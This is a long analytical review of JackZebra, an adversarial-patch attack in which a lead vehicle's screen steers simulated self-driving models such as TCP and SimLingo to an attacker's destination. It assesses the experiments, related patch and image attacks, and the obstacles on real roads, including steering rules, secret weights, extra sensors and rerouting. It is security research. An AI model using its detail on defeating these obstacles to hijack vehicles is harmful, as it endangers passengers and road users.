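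The opponent in this algorithm is fairly weak because it takes a single step at a time, based on one frame, and keeps the same disturbance for the following frames. A background change that causes the model to make errors on one street may have little effect on the next, so training prepares the patch for a bad background, though not necessarily the worst one. Wang and colleagues could prove that their method converges to a solution because their opponent only adjusts a few weights. Their proof doesn't cover an opponent that changes pixels and acts through a neural network.

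### How well the training matches the road

The factor $(1-m)$ in the objective restricts $\delta_b$ to pixels outside the patch. Sunlight on the screen, a colour shift and rain between the cars change pixels inside the patch, so $\delta_b$ cannot reproduce these effects. A patch could therefore do very well in this training and still fail because of glare.

Changes of viewpoint are missing too. When the lead vehicle drifts sideways or gets closer, the patch moves or grows in the image. Adding a little noise to each background pixel doesn't reproduce either change, and the published algorithm uses one mask, so the patch always occupies the same pixels. This matters less in the simulation than it would on a road, since the autopilot keeps the lead vehicle about 12 metres ahead. Even so, if the gap grew from 10 to 14 metres, a 1.5-metre screen would shrink from 101 to 72 pixels wide.

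Any other variety has to come from the recorded frames. Sun and colleagues compare the random choice of frames to expectation over transformation, because the frames can differ in street, weather and traffic. The comparison is fair in one respect, since training averages over frames. But the worst-case part of the training therefore covers only the added noise, and a patch that works on five frames and fails on the sixth can still have a good average.

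There are also only six frames for each steering direction. At 12 metres, the patch in the table above has about 12,000 adjustable colour values, which is a lot for fitting six frames. Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, drew new random views throughout training. In preliminary experiments, they found that a disturbance optimised to work on many images did not necessarily keep working when the viewpoint changed.

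Some evidence, however, suggests that noise in training can help with changes it doesn't resemble. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), altered images prepared only for random noise also remained effective after other image transformations much better than ordinary altered images did. But the noise in that study also fell on the pixels the attacker had altered, whereas JackZebra's opponent does not change the patch.

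The second disturbance, $\delta_s$, better reflects what makes hijacking difficult, because it can move the target point away from where the attacker wants the car to go. How much this helps depends on the maximum size of $\delta_s$, which is unpublished. Moving a target point 20 metres ahead by 2 metres to the side changes its direction by about 6 degrees, while the victim's own route may turn by 90 degrees at a junction. For a conflict that large, the attacker has to train the patch on recorded frames in which the navigation input already points away from the attacker's route.

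The loss function raises a separate question. Sun and colleagues write it as a cross-entropy,

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_f\big(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t},\, \tilde{V},\, \tilde{S}\big),$$

where $\tilde{V}$ and $\tilde{S}$ are the disturbed inputs. This is the usual loss for a model that writes text, since such a model gives a probability for each possible next word, based on the words before it. Both driving models in the hijacking experiments output waypoints as coordinates in metres, with no probabilities attached.

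The formula could be shorthand for something else. If each waypoint coordinate is treated as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed width $\sigma$, then

$$-\log p(y^*_t) = \frac{(y^*_t - y_t)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

and the loss is simply the squared distance between the predicted and target waypoints. Like the loss for the billboard images, it would penalise errors in both directions. For the 6-degree patch, the target for a waypoint 10 metres ahead would be about 1 metre to the side. Another possibility is that the loss applies to the short comment SimLingo writes before its waypoints. But a patch that makes the model write "turn right" wouldn't necessarily turn the car by a chosen angle.

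The patches led simulated cars around corners, so they must tolerate some change of viewpoint. Either the six frames are enough to produce that tolerance, or the software does something that the equations leave out. Sun and colleagues don't report results for patches trained without the opponent, so its contribution is unknown. The closest available figure is the gain of 4 to 7 points that Wang and colleagues measured for image transformations, but their opponent chose among real changes to the whole image.

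### The weather test

To test the effect of weather and light in the February version, Sun and colleagues picked one of the attacker's routes at random and repeated the hijacking with different sun heights, cloud cover, rainfall and amounts of water on the ground. They measured the hijacking compliance rate (HCR), the share of the route's length that the victim follows.

| Condition | Noon | Sunset |
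|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 100% |
| Cloudy | 100% | 55.4% |
| Wet | 100% | 100% |
| Wet and cloudy | 100% | 100% |
| Light rain | 100% | Not shown |
| Moderate rain | 100% | 100% |
| Heavy rain | 55.4% | 55.4% |

The text mentions 14 conditions, but the chart shows 13. The chart's labels match the 14 standard weather settings in CARLA's *Python API Reference*, except that light rain at sunset is missing. Since moderate rain at sunset caused no problem, the missing result would probably not change the conclusion.

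All three failures have the same compliance rate, which suggests that the victim left the attacker's route at the same place each time, probably at a junction. If so, the successes in the other conditions mainly show that the patches were strong enough at that junction. The attack might have succeeded in heavy rain on a route with an easier junction, or failed in more conditions on a route with a harder one. Each condition also has only one value, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

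Sun and colleagues attribute the two failures in heavy rain to blur, writing that accumulated water distorts the victim's view and falling rain hides the patch's details. Falling rain is the more convincing explanation. CARLA's setting for water on the ground controls the area of puddles on the road, according to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing test scenes. The wet conditions without rain all reached 100%, so puddles alone didn't stop the attack. The rain and puddle settings affect only the camera image, so the test leaves out other effects of real rain, such as longer braking distances.

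The explanation for the cloudy sunset is that low sunlight reflects off the back of the lead vehicle as it turns at the junction, changing the colours of the patch. This may be what happened, but the attack succeeded at a clear sunset, which should produce a stronger reflection, and also at a wet, cloudy sunset. Small differences in timing could have decided the outcome in all of these runs, and only repeated runs could rule that out.

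If the explanations are right, all three failures come from changes to the patch's own pixels that the opponent used in training could not produce. Sun and colleagues note that such conditions also make ordinary self-driving difficult. Separating the two effects would require measuring how well the victim follows its own route in the same rain without an attack.

The conditions do not include night or fog, although the introduction to the February version lists both among those the patches are designed to withstand. Sun and colleagues varied four CARLA settings, but not the separate one for fog density. Night would be a useful test because a real screen is then much brighter than its surroundings. Night was the hardest condition in the outdoor test of ControlLoc, the attack on object trackers.

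### The traffic test

The February version also reports a test with three levels of traffic, in which the victim followed the attacker's entire route every time. The text and the table differ on how much traffic there was.

| Traffic | Vehicles per lane (text) | Vehicles per lane (table) | Vehicles per junction (both) | Spacing (table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 m |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 6 | 15 m |
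| Heavy | 4 | 8 | 12 | 10 m |

The table lists exactly twice as many vehicles per lane as the text. This doesn't affect the compliance rate, but "heavy" could mean four vehicles in a lane or eight.

The victim followed the whole route at every traffic level. Sun and colleagues credit the min-max training, which they say already takes different traffic volumes into account. But in the published algorithm, the opponent can only add limited noise to the background, which can't create a realistic extra car. Any traffic the patches were trained to handle must therefore have been in the recorded frames. A simpler explanation is that other cars change little in the part of the image that matters, as long as the screen stays in view. Given the victim's success, probably no car ever pulled into the gap between the two vehicles.

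## What do the hijacking experiments show?

In simulation, JackZebra led the victim vehicle to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of the two driving models, SimLingo and TCP. The routes were short, and Sun and colleagues report no run in which the lead vehicle drives ahead with its screen blank. The experiments therefore show that a lead vehicle displaying changing patches can draw a simulated car off its route, but not how much the patches contribute.

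All the evidence comes from one research group. Sun and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 6 February 2026, and the later version still has a placeholder for the conference name. There seems to be no independent replication, published reply or peer-reviewed version yet.

### Thirteen starting points with three hijacks each

Sun and colleagues picked 13 ordinary routes at random from Bench2Drive and planned three attack routes from the start of each, with one, two and three junctions. At the first junction, the victim's route uses one exit, leaving the attacker two others, excluding a U-turn. The shortest attack route takes one of these and ends at the next junction. The longer routes take the other, and the attacker has the same kind of choice at later junctions.

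In the later version's results, a victim unaffected by the attack turns off at the first junction and never reaches the attacker's destination, so a hijack is unlikely to succeed by accident.

| Junctions | Mean route length | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 m | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 134.6 m | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 175.4 m | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All | 126.0 m | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

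The hijacking success rate (HSR), the share of trials in which the victim reaches the attacker's destination, is therefore 87% for both models. If the 39 runs were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 73% and 96%. They aren't quite independent, because all three attack routes from one starting point approach the same first junction. A junction where the attack happens to work well can contribute up to three successes. (Another table in the later version lists 14 one-junction routes for TCP, with 13 successes, so the TCP total might really be 34 of 40.)

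TCP's hijacking result and its Bench2Drive score measure different things, so the hijacking result can look surprisingly good even though TCP completes only 15% of Bench2Drive's routes without an infraction. A hijack succeeds if the victim comes within 6 metres of the attacker's destination in under 10 minutes, whatever happens on the way. A car that scraped another vehicle and kept going would still count as a success, but it would not in the painted-line test by Boloor and colleagues.

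### Partial success and steering

On average, SimLingo followed 91.4% of the attack route and TCP followed 92.9% (the hijacking compliance rate, or HCR). If every successful run counts as 100%, the five failures must average only about 33% for SimLingo and 45% for TCP, so the high averages don't mean that the failed hijacks nearly worked.

Part of the compliance rate is not caused by the attack, because the ordinary route and the attack route are identical up to the first junction. If that shared stretch is 30 metres of a 67.9-metre route, a victim unaffected by the patches still has a compliance rate of 44%.

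The steering compliance rate (SCR) is the share of patch changes after which the victim's steering moves in the intended direction. It is 73.3% for SimLingo and 77.9% for TCP (78.8% in the text of the later version). Steering left or right at random would give a rate of about 50%, so the victims' responses were roughly halfway between chance and full compliance. The success rate can still be high because feedback lets the attacker correct a wrong response a moment later, as long as the victim hasn't yet committed to the wrong exit.

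### How long is "long-horizon"?

The attack that Sun and colleagues call "long-horizon" lasts longer than the effect of a misread stop sign, but it covers much less distance than a taxi ride across town. At 10 metres per second, the average attack route takes 7 seconds with one junction, 13 with two and 18 with three, not counting stops. In the February version, the hijacked SimLingo car followed the attack route for 122.2 metres on average. That might take a passenger around a couple of corners, while a ride across town is several kilometres long.

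One example in the February version is even shorter, going by its printed times. The lead vehicle merges in front of the victim at half a second, and the victim arrives at two seconds. The victim would have to drive at 122 km/h to cover an average one-junction route in two seconds, so either the times are wrong or this route was much shorter than average.

How the attack would do on a longer trip is a matter of extrapolation. As an illustration, assume that the attack has the same chance $p$ of succeeding at every junction, regardless of what happened at the others. The three-junction results then give

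$$p^3 = \frac{10}{13}, \qquad p \approx 0.92, \qquad p^{10} \approx 0.42.$$

At 92% per junction, the attacker would succeed at all ten junctions of a ten-junction route 42% of the time. The same rate predicts 11.9 successes on the 13 one-junction routes and 10.9 on the two-junction routes, which is close to the actual results. But the sample is only 13 routes, so the true success rate at three junctions could plausibly be between 46% and 95%, which would put the rate at ten junctions between 8% and 84%.

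### Two explanations for the failures

Whether the chances are equal depends on why hijacks fail, and the two versions give different reasons. According to the February version, two of the five SimLingo failures happened because CARLA crashed, and in the other three the attack route turned by more than 90 degrees. Excluding the crashes, 34 of 37 hijacks succeeded.

If sharp turns explain every genuine failure, the number of junctions matters mainly because a longer route is more likely to include a sharp turn. An attacker could use a map to avoid such turns and perhaps do much better than 42% over ten junctions.

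But the February version also says that hijacking gets harder as the victim moves further from its own route, because it keeps steering back. If so, later junctions would be harder than the first, and 42% would be too high. The totals in the table are compatible with either account, allowing for an occasional extra failure.

In one failure, the attack route turned right by 135 degrees. The victim started the turn but couldn't complete it, and both vehicles stopped in the junction without crashing. Even an inattentive passenger would probably notice the stop.

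The later version reports the same SimLingo total but attributes the failures to the environment instead. This matters for judging the threat because an attacker can see sharp turns on a map but may not discover an unfavourable environment until he is driving through it.

### How strongly does the victim's own navigation pull?

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) measured how strongly driving models follow their target points without an attack.

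Two versions of TransFuser, a driving model that combines a camera with lidar, were trained for the hijacking experiments. One version received target points an average of 30 metres apart. The other received only commands such as "turn right". Both drove routes of about 1.5 kilometres in two CARLA towns that were not in their training data.

| Navigation input | Share of route completed | Route deviations per km |
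|---|---|---|
| Target points | 84% | 0.00 |
| Commands | 56% | 0.86 |

A route deviation means the car takes a wrong turn or ends up more than 30 metres from its lane. Training the command version on shifted and rotated camera views, a common way to teach a model to recover from steering errors, didn't close the gap. The command version still completed only 54% of the route.

To find out why target points help so much, Jaeger and colleagues forced TransFuser and another model, LAV, out of their lane and looked at the waypoints. Both models' waypoints bent towards the nearest target point. The expert driver in the training data always drives through these points, so the models learn to steer straight at them in unfamiliar situations. This usually brings the car back to the middle of its lane, but it goes wrong if the next target point is around a corner. TCP, one of the two models that JackZebra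 attacks, cut a turn this way at night and drove into the opposite lane.

The strength of the pull depends on the network's design. TransFuser averages its image features over the whole scene, which discards information about where things are. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which keeps that information, collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding the shifted and rotated views reduced the rate to 0.10. So a model that uses the image better depends less on its target points, but a patch may also have more influence over it.

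These results make the hijacking of TCP more impressive. On a benchmark of 36 routes, TCP deviated from its route once every 50 kilometres. At that rate, it would be expected to deviate about 0.1 times over the 4.9 kilometres of the 39 attack routes. Yet the 34 successful hijacks of TCP include 65 wrong decisions at junctions. The copy of TCP that Sun and colleagues used probably drives worse than the benchmarked one, but ordinary navigation errors can't explain a difference this large. Something about the lead vehicle or its screen must have caused the wrong decisions.

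TCP and SimLingo each reached the attacker's destination 34 times, although one might expect TCP to resist the attack better than SimLingo, which drives about equally well with target points or commands. The patches may have been strong enough to overcome either model's navigation, or both models may have been responding to something other than the patches.

It isn't obvious how the target point pulls on the victim after the first junction. Suppose the victim went straight on instead of turning left, and its next target point is 20 metres down the road on the left. Once the victim is 10 metres past the junction, that point is 117 degrees to its left, which is behind it. Jaeger and colleagues didn't test this situation, and it is very unlikely to occur in the training data because the expert never misses a turn. A commercial navigation system would also compute a new route after a missed turn,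 which could direct the car back towards its destination or, for a while, where the attacker wants it to go.

### Would the victim have followed a blank screen?

No run separates the effect of the lead vehicle from the effect of the image on its screen, so a car that tends to follow the vehicle ahead could produce much the same results as one that responds to the patches.

Repeating the 39 routes with a blank screen and again with a random pattern would show how many of the 34 hijacks were due to the patches. The patches would account for only nine if the victim also followed the blank screen on 25 routes, and for all 34 if it never did. The random pattern should be tested too because, as in the DERAIL experiments, it can have a surprisingly large effect by itself.

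The steering compliance rate also can't show whether the victim was obeying the patch or just following the lead vehicle. The software shows a left patch when the victim is to the right of the attacker's route. A victim that was following the lead vehicle would also steer left in that position, and the test would record it as obeying the patch. Heavy rain hides the lead vehicle as well as its screen, so the failed hijacks in rain fit both explanations.

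Some evidence suggests that the victim does not simply follow the vehicle ahead. TCP rarely took a wrong turn on the benchmark, even though traffic there is dense and other cars presumably turned off in front of it many times. In a separate test, smoothing the camera image reduced the number of hijacks, which suggests that the pattern matters. Neither result rules out that a vehicle that stays directly ahead and adjusts to the victim's speed has a stronger effect than ordinary traffic.

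If a blank screen worked as well as a patch, the driving models would be less secure, because an attacker wouldn't need a copy of the model, a patch bank or even a screen. But this would be a different weakness from the one Sun and colleagues describe, and defences that look for adversarial patches wouldn't stop it.

It is also unclear how much the feedback loop and the min-max training contributed, because Sun and colleagues didn't test either separately. The 34 hijacks therefore measure the performance of the whole system, and one strong patch per junction might have produced nearly as many.

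### How normal did the driving look?

A hijacking is more likely to go unnoticed if the car drives as it usually does. In the later version, Sun and colleagues compared hijacked driving with ordinary driving on the same roads. For the ordinary runs, they gave the victim the attack route as its own route, a sensible way to keep the number and sharpness of the turns equal. The first three rows of the table show averages.

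| Measure | Ordinary driving | Hijacked driving | Range, ordinary | Range, hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the path | 3.47 | 2.89 | 0.20 to 36.79 | 0.51 to 9.17 |
| Hard brakes | 97.5 | 43.6 | 19 to 300 | 19 to 89 |
| Steering reversals | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.64 | 0.06 to 0.32 |
| Red-light violations | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | – | – |
| Stop-sign violations | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | – | – |

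By the first three measures, hijacked driving was no rougher than ordinary driving. The software probably counts every frame in which the car decelerates by more than 3 metres per second squared as a hard brake, because 97 separate hard brakes on a route of about 126 metres would be one every 1.3 metres. At 20 frames per second, the averages would then correspond to 4.9 seconds of hard braking in ordinary driving and 2.2 seconds under attack, about the time a car needs to stop once from 24 km/h.

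The curvature values are stranger. Curvature is normally one divided by the radius of the turn, so a mean of 3.47 per metre would mean a circle with a radius of 29 centimetres. If the unit is degrees per metre, the highest value still means a radius of 1.6 metres, and no ordinary car can turn that tightly. A nearly stationary car can produce such values if its measured position jitters. If that happened here, a few stops could dominate the average. The steering reversals must be reported as a rate, since the mean is below one, but without a unit it is hard to say whether a passenger would feel them.

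The two conditions also differ in more than the patch. Sun and colleagues explain that hijacked cars brake less because the lead vehicle keeps a steady distance ahead of them, which implies that the ordinary runs had no such vehicle. A car without a patch, driving ahead at a steady speed, might smooth the victim's driving just as well.

The stop-sign violations might have a similar explanation. Both vehicles stop when the lead vehicle reaches the sign. After the lead vehicle moves off, the victim has to drive up to the line and stop again, and in two of the five hijacked cases it didn't make that second stop. Sun and colleagues compare this to the rolling stops common among human drivers, and attribute it to the fine control that a second stop requires. But the victim might make the same mistake behind any car. The difference could also be due to chance. If two of the ten stop-sign cases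 would have been violations regardless of hijacking, both would fall among the five hijacked cases 22% of the time.

There were no red-light violations in seven cases, which is encouraging for the attacker, but the true rate could still be as high as about 35%. The 39 routes include 78 junctions, so the test of traffic rules covers only a small part of the driving. The measures also omit collisions and lane departures, which are among the most obvious signs that something is wrong.

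Zeng and colleagues tested whether drivers noticed the attack in their GPS study, but nobody tested whether people notice this hijacking. The JackZebra statistics show only that the victim's movements resembled ordinary driving by some measures. A passenger could still notice that the taxi is following the same car around every corner.

### Do the patches work on another model?

An attacker may not have the exact model the victim is running, for example because the manufacturer has updated the software. In the later version of their paper, Sun and colleagues tested whether patches still work in this case. They optimised patches on one version of TCP, from a collection called Bench2DriveZoo, and used them against two other versions.

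The first target was a version called OpenDrive, which has the same ResNet-34 image encoder but a different recurrent decoder size and different output layers. The second was the same model after 15 more rounds of training on Bench2Drive data. The table shows the results on four attack routes, in percent.

| Route | OpenDrive: HCR | OpenDrive: SCR | Retrained: HCR | Retrained: SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
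| 013 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 72.3 |
| 020 | 100 | 84.7 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| 058 | 100 | 89.2 | 100 | 70.8 |
| 098 | 100 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 |

The 100% compliance rate reported in the text is true only of the original OpenDrive model. On two of the four routes, the retrained model left the attack route early and probably missed the destination. Its average steering compliance was 73%, compared with 87% for the original.

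If this drop is typical, software updates could weaken an attack, since they often involve retraining. The drop is unexpected because retraining should have made the target more similar to the model that produced the patches, which had presumably also learned from Bench2Drive data. With only four routes, though, the drop may be due to chance.

The steering rate for route 020 is 84.72%, which requires at least 72 patch changes unless it is an average over several runs. On a three-junction route of average length, that would be one change every 2.4 metres. Either the screen switches far more often than expected with a 4-degree threshold, or the measure counts individual frames.

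Sun and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but all three models are variants of TCP with the same type of encoder. A car maker's model might have a different architecture and different training data from the attacker's copy. Using patches optimised on SimLingo against TCP, or the reverse, would have been a much harder test, and the researchers already had both models running.

The missing blank-screen test also makes the transfer results harder to interpret. If the victim follows the lead vehicle regardless of the image, the patches will seem to transfer perfectly to any model that does the same.

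### A model car and a phone screen

The later version includes the only test outside simulation. It used a model car and a phone that displayed the patches, in two indoor locations with different lighting. The car had instructions to drive straight ahead throughout. Sun and colleagues switched the patches according to a fixed script and recorded the steering angle, with negative values meaning left.

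| Patch | Mean steering, environment 1 | Mean steering, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.4° | +0.3° |
| Left | −20.5° | Not tested |
| Straight | Close to 0° | +0.2° |
| Right | +13.1° | +10.0° |

This is the best evidence that the images themselves affect the steering. The paper doesn't make clear whether the lead car was present in the runs without a patch, so that comparison has the same weakness as the simulated ones. But the comparison between patches doesn't depend on those runs. The same phone displayed three patterns, and the car steered left, straight or right depending on the pattern. The straight patch shows that a bright pattern in front of the camera doesn't turn the car by itself. If the lead car drove straight ahead throughout, only the content of the patches can explain the difference.

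The test also shows that a patch can still work when displayed on a real screen and filmed by a real camera, at least indoors. The researchers credit changes they made to the images during training, including blur and random variations in brightness, contrast and size. These changes resemble what happens to a patch in the real world much more closely than the background noise in the published min-max algorithm does. The result therefore supports ordinary training on varied images more than the min-max step.

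However, the steering was uneven. On average, the left patch turned the wheels about one and a half times as far as the right patch did in the same room, and the steering peaked at −50 degrees. On a car with 2.9 metres between its axles, that angle would give a turning radius of 2.4 metres, far tighter than a normal junction requires. An attacker could try to correct such swings by switching patches, but this test followed a fixed script regardless of how the car responded.

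The car's reported compliance rates also mean something different from those in the simulation. The car had no destination or attack route, so its HCR of 100% means only that it completed the scripted sequence. Its steering compliance was 83.3% in the first environment, which could be five correct responses out of six, and 100% in the second.

Most importantly, the model car had no route and was always instructed to go straight, so the patches were never tested against a target point around a corner. In the simulation, the victim had its own route and the attacker reacted to the victim's movements, but the effect of the patches is hard to separate from that of the lead vehicle. The model car experiment shows the effect of the patches more clearly, but in a much easier task.

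## Would the attack work on vehicles now on public roads?

JackZebra, as published, would probably fail against a robotaxi. The simulated victims had a single front camera, publicly available weights, a fixed route and no human supervision. Robotaxis differ on all of these points and may also have rules that limit what the driving model can do. Secret weights and steering rules are serious obstacles, but remote staff would hardly matter unless something else went wrong first. The evidence is indirect because Sun and colleagues didn't test the attack on a full-size car.

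| In the JackZebra tests | On the road | Effect on a hijacking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller follows the waypoints | Possibly extra rules on steering | Can block it | Simulated attacks on two driving programs |
| Public weights | Secret weights | Much harder | Weak transfer between models, failed sign attacks on commercial cars |
| One front camera | Several cameras, often with radar and lidar | Probably harder | Digital attack on one camera-and-lidar model |
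| Fixed target points | New route after a wrong turn | Unclear | No test |
| No staff | Remote assistance on request | Mostly untouched | Companies' own accounts |

### Stopping a car is easier than steering it

A driving model is only one part of the software that moves a car. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether patches that mislead the model also change what the car does. They attacked three complete driving programs from the CARLA leaderboard without changing their code. Two of them, NEAT and TCP, output waypoints, and JackZebra also attacks TCP. The third, Rails, outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. The attacker had each model's weights but no access to the rest of the program, and placed one patch in the scene that couldn't be changed afterwards.

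To stop a car that follows waypoints, the optimiser looks for the patch that minimises

$$A_{\text{stop}} = \sum_i \lVert (x_i, y_i) \rVert^2,$$

where $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position of waypoint $i$ relative to the car. The sum is smallest when every waypoint lies where the car already is. TCP's waypoints are half a second apart, so waypoints at 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres mean a speed of 4 metres per second and give a sum of 120. If the patch pulls them in to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres, the speed drops to 1 metre per second and the sum to 7.5. For Rails, the patch only has to raise the brake command.

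All three cars stopped and failed to finish their routes. TCP drove on past a patch of random noise, and also past a patch whose optimisation ignored the simulator's lighting. Only the fully optimised patch stopped it, in three out of three trials. The JackZebra experiments lack this kind of comparison. (Wong and colleagues switched off CARLA's lighting effects on the patch itself, so it looked more like a lit screen than a print.)

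The steering attacks instead targeted a chosen speed and steering angle. On a straight road, the patch had to send the car left into the opposing lane. On a right-hand bend, it had to make the car drive straight on. Both attacks failed, even though cancelling a turn had been comparatively easy with painted lines and billboards.

The patches did mislead the models. On the straight road, TCP's waypoints pointed left, as the attacker wanted, but the car didn't steer left. When the waypoints point too far away from the next target point, TCP and NEAT both ignore them and steer towards the target point. To check that this rule was responsible, Wong and colleagues bypassed the model and set its output to a constant left turn. The car still stayed in its lane, so no patch could have succeeded there.

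With the rule switched off, the patch made TCP leave its lane. NEAT still took the bend, probably because its PID controller didn't pass on the fairly small change in the waypoints. When the researchers switched off NEAT's rules and changed the waypoints by a large amount by hand, NEAT left its lane too.

Stopping the car therefore worked across programs because nothing after the model prevented it. A rule about target points limits the car's direction but not its speed. A rule that overrode the brakes would also be dangerous, since braking is often the right response to something unexpected. However, Wong and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each program and didn't test whether a patch made for one would work on another. To steer the car, an attacker would also have to get past each program's own rules and controller.

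Wong and colleagues tested only two places in one simulated town. They also report no steering results for Rails, which has neither target points nor waypoints. Those results would have shown whether a patch can steer a car when no such rule stops it.

### Two opposite results for TCP

With JackZebra, Sun and colleagues led TCP to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. JackZebra's screen stays in view longer than a fixed patch, and its feedback loop can correct errors, but neither would help against a rule that overrides even a constant left turn. Because the rule acts after the model, it also makes no difference whether TCP was responding to the patches or to the lead vehicle.

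Either the rule was missing from the copy of TCP that Sun and colleagues used, then, or their junctions didn't trigger it. Wong and colleagues calculated that the rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible at no less than 30% of locations in their town. If the same were true of the junctions in the JackZebra tests, all 13 one-junction hijacks of TCP would have succeeded with a probability of only

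$$0.7^{13} \approx 1\%.$$

The comparison is rough because the 30% covers all kinds of locations in a single town, but it still makes a missing or inactive rule the more likely explanation. If so, the hijacks of TCP show what happens to a driving model with few safeguards around it.

A commercial car may well have more rules around its driving model, though they could be quite different from TCP's. Such rules can cause errors in ordinary driving. TCP's is too crude to copy as it stands, because a car that always steered towards its next target point couldn't go round a parked lorry.

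### Secret weights

In the later version of *Beyond Crash*, Sun and colleagues state that an attacker can obtain the weights of the victim's driving model from the car's make and model. This is true of a research model that anyone can download. An attacker who knows the make of a commercial car knows whose software it runs, but doesn't have the weights. He would have to prepare his patches on another driving model, and they might not work on the car's.

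JackZebra's transfer test used only variants of TCP. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) report a harder test in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They tried their attack, AFM, on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and on TransFuser, the camera-and-lidar model from the previous section. They class TransFuser as modular because it has specialised parts for each sensor. Both models contain a Transformer, a type of network that weighs how different parts of its input relate to each other.

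AFM is a digital attack. It changes the whole camera image slightly after the camera has recorded it. The attacker needs gradients from the Transformer that processes the images but no access to the part that plans the path. AFM compresses the image, converts the result into noise with a generative model, and adds small changes before turning it back into an image. Over 50 rounds, it adjusts these changes to minimise

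$$\mathcal{L} = -3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} - 4.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} + 6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{constraint}}.$$

The first term rewards changes to the model's features, with triple weight on the lower 45% of the view, which is mostly road. The second rewards changes in the areas that the Transformer relies on most. The third keeps the image looking natural. No term specifies which way the car should go, so an attacker can't use AFM to send it to a particular exit.

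An attack counts as successful if it causes a collision, takes the car off the road or moves it too far from its lane.

| Images prepared on | Tested on | Success rate | Average shift of the waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | SimLingo | 86–87% | 3.0–3.4 m |
| TransFuser | TransFuser | 69–88% | 3.7–4.9 m |
| TransFuser | SimLingo | 46.7% | 1.2 m |
| SimLingo | TransFuser | 12.8% | 0.5 m |

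Without access to the target model, the attack's success rate falls by roughly half in one direction and by more than four fifths in the other. The five older methods in the comparison show the same pattern, succeeding 45% to 51% of the time against SimLingo and 3% to 13% against TransFuser. So success depends much more on the target model than on the attack method. SimLingo may simply be sensitive to any disturbance of its image, and a test with random noise would have shown whether it is.

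Even the higher rate would be poor for a hijacker. If the attack succeeded 46.7% of the time at each junction, it would steer a car through three junctions in a row about 10% of the time. The 46.7% also includes every kind of dangerous error, not only turns in the direction the hijacker wants.

Zeng and colleagues also ran AFM in closed loop on ten Bench2Drive routes. They had full access to SimLingo's image encoder and altered every tenth frame. The car completed 17% of its route on average, compared with 100% without an attack. It got stuck on six routes and strayed from its route on two. All six methods left the car stuck on at least half the routes, and none caused a route deviation on more than two, so stopping the car was easier than diverting it, as in the leaderboard study.

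AFM takes about 6.7 seconds to prepare each image. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a real car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 67 metres in that time. The paper suggests printing the patterns as patches for billboards or traffic lights, but doesn't test this.

### Published attacks on commercial cars

The most direct evidence about real products concerns traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on four commercial cars. Some of the attacks hide a real sign from the car, and others make it report a sign that isn't there. Two of the 30 combinations tested succeeded, a rate of 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the published results. Commercial systems therefore aren't immune, but an attack that works on a research model usually fails on them.

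Part of the drop probably comes from weak transfer, since researchers designed the attacks on academic models. The study identifies another likely cause, which it calls spatial memorization. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, even if the sign disappears from later frames.

This makes it much harder to hide a sign. Suppose the car records 60 frames as it approaches, and an attack hides the sign in 95% of them. Counted frame by frame, the attack looks almost perfect. But a car with this kind of memory misses the sign only if the attack works in all 60 frames. If the frames were independent, that would happen

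$$0.95^{60} \approx 5\%$$

of the time. For an attacker who wants to create a false sign, the same memory is an advantage. If one detection were enough, an attack that worked in only 5% of frames would succeed 95% of the time.

Sign memory wouldn't hinder JackZebra in the same way, because JackZebra's patches don't have to hide anything and can fail in some frames as long as the car steers the way the attacker wants on average. But other features missing from the academic tests can make a large difference to hijacking a real car. For example, a driving system that combines information over several seconds might respond differently to a patch than TCP does.

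### More cameras, radar and lidar

Both driving models that JackZebra attacks use a single front camera. Robotaxis usually have several cameras, and many add radar and lidar. Wong and colleagues list nine open-source research programs from the CARLA leaderboard. All nine use cameras and three also use lidar, but none of the three programs they attacked uses lidar.

AFM's results on TransFuser show that lidar doesn't necessarily protect a car whose camera image is wrong. The attack left the lidar data alone and still succeeded 69% to 88% of the time when the attacker had access to TransFuser's Transformer. But AFM alters the entire camera image, whereas a screen on a vehicle 12 metres ahead covers about 0.2% of it, so we can infer little from the test about whether such a small patch could outweigh the other sensors.

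Sun and colleagues cite other work in which attackers fooled camera and lidar at the same time. So extra sensors don't remove the risk, but an attacker must do more than change an image on a screen.

Lidar can show that an obstacle is false or that a vehicle hasn't moved, but it can't show which exit from a junction leads to the passenger's hotel, because the left exit and the road straight ahead are both real and clear. Extra cameras might help more, because they show the side roads from angles where the attacker's screen isn't visible, which could strengthen the model's tendency to follow its own route. Neither version of the paper tests whether extra cameras have this effect.

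### Rerouting after a wrong turn

In the simulation, the attacked vehicles kept their original target points after the first wrong turn. Live rerouting would replace those points, which could help either the attacker or the defender.

Suppose a car is driving east through a grid of streets, and its destination is to the north. It should turn left at the first junction, but the attacker keeps it going straight. With fixed target points, the next one would now be behind the car. With live rerouting, the new route continues straight to the second junction and turns left there. Until the car reaches that junction, its navigation also directs it straight ahead, so the attack doesn't have to work against the navigation.

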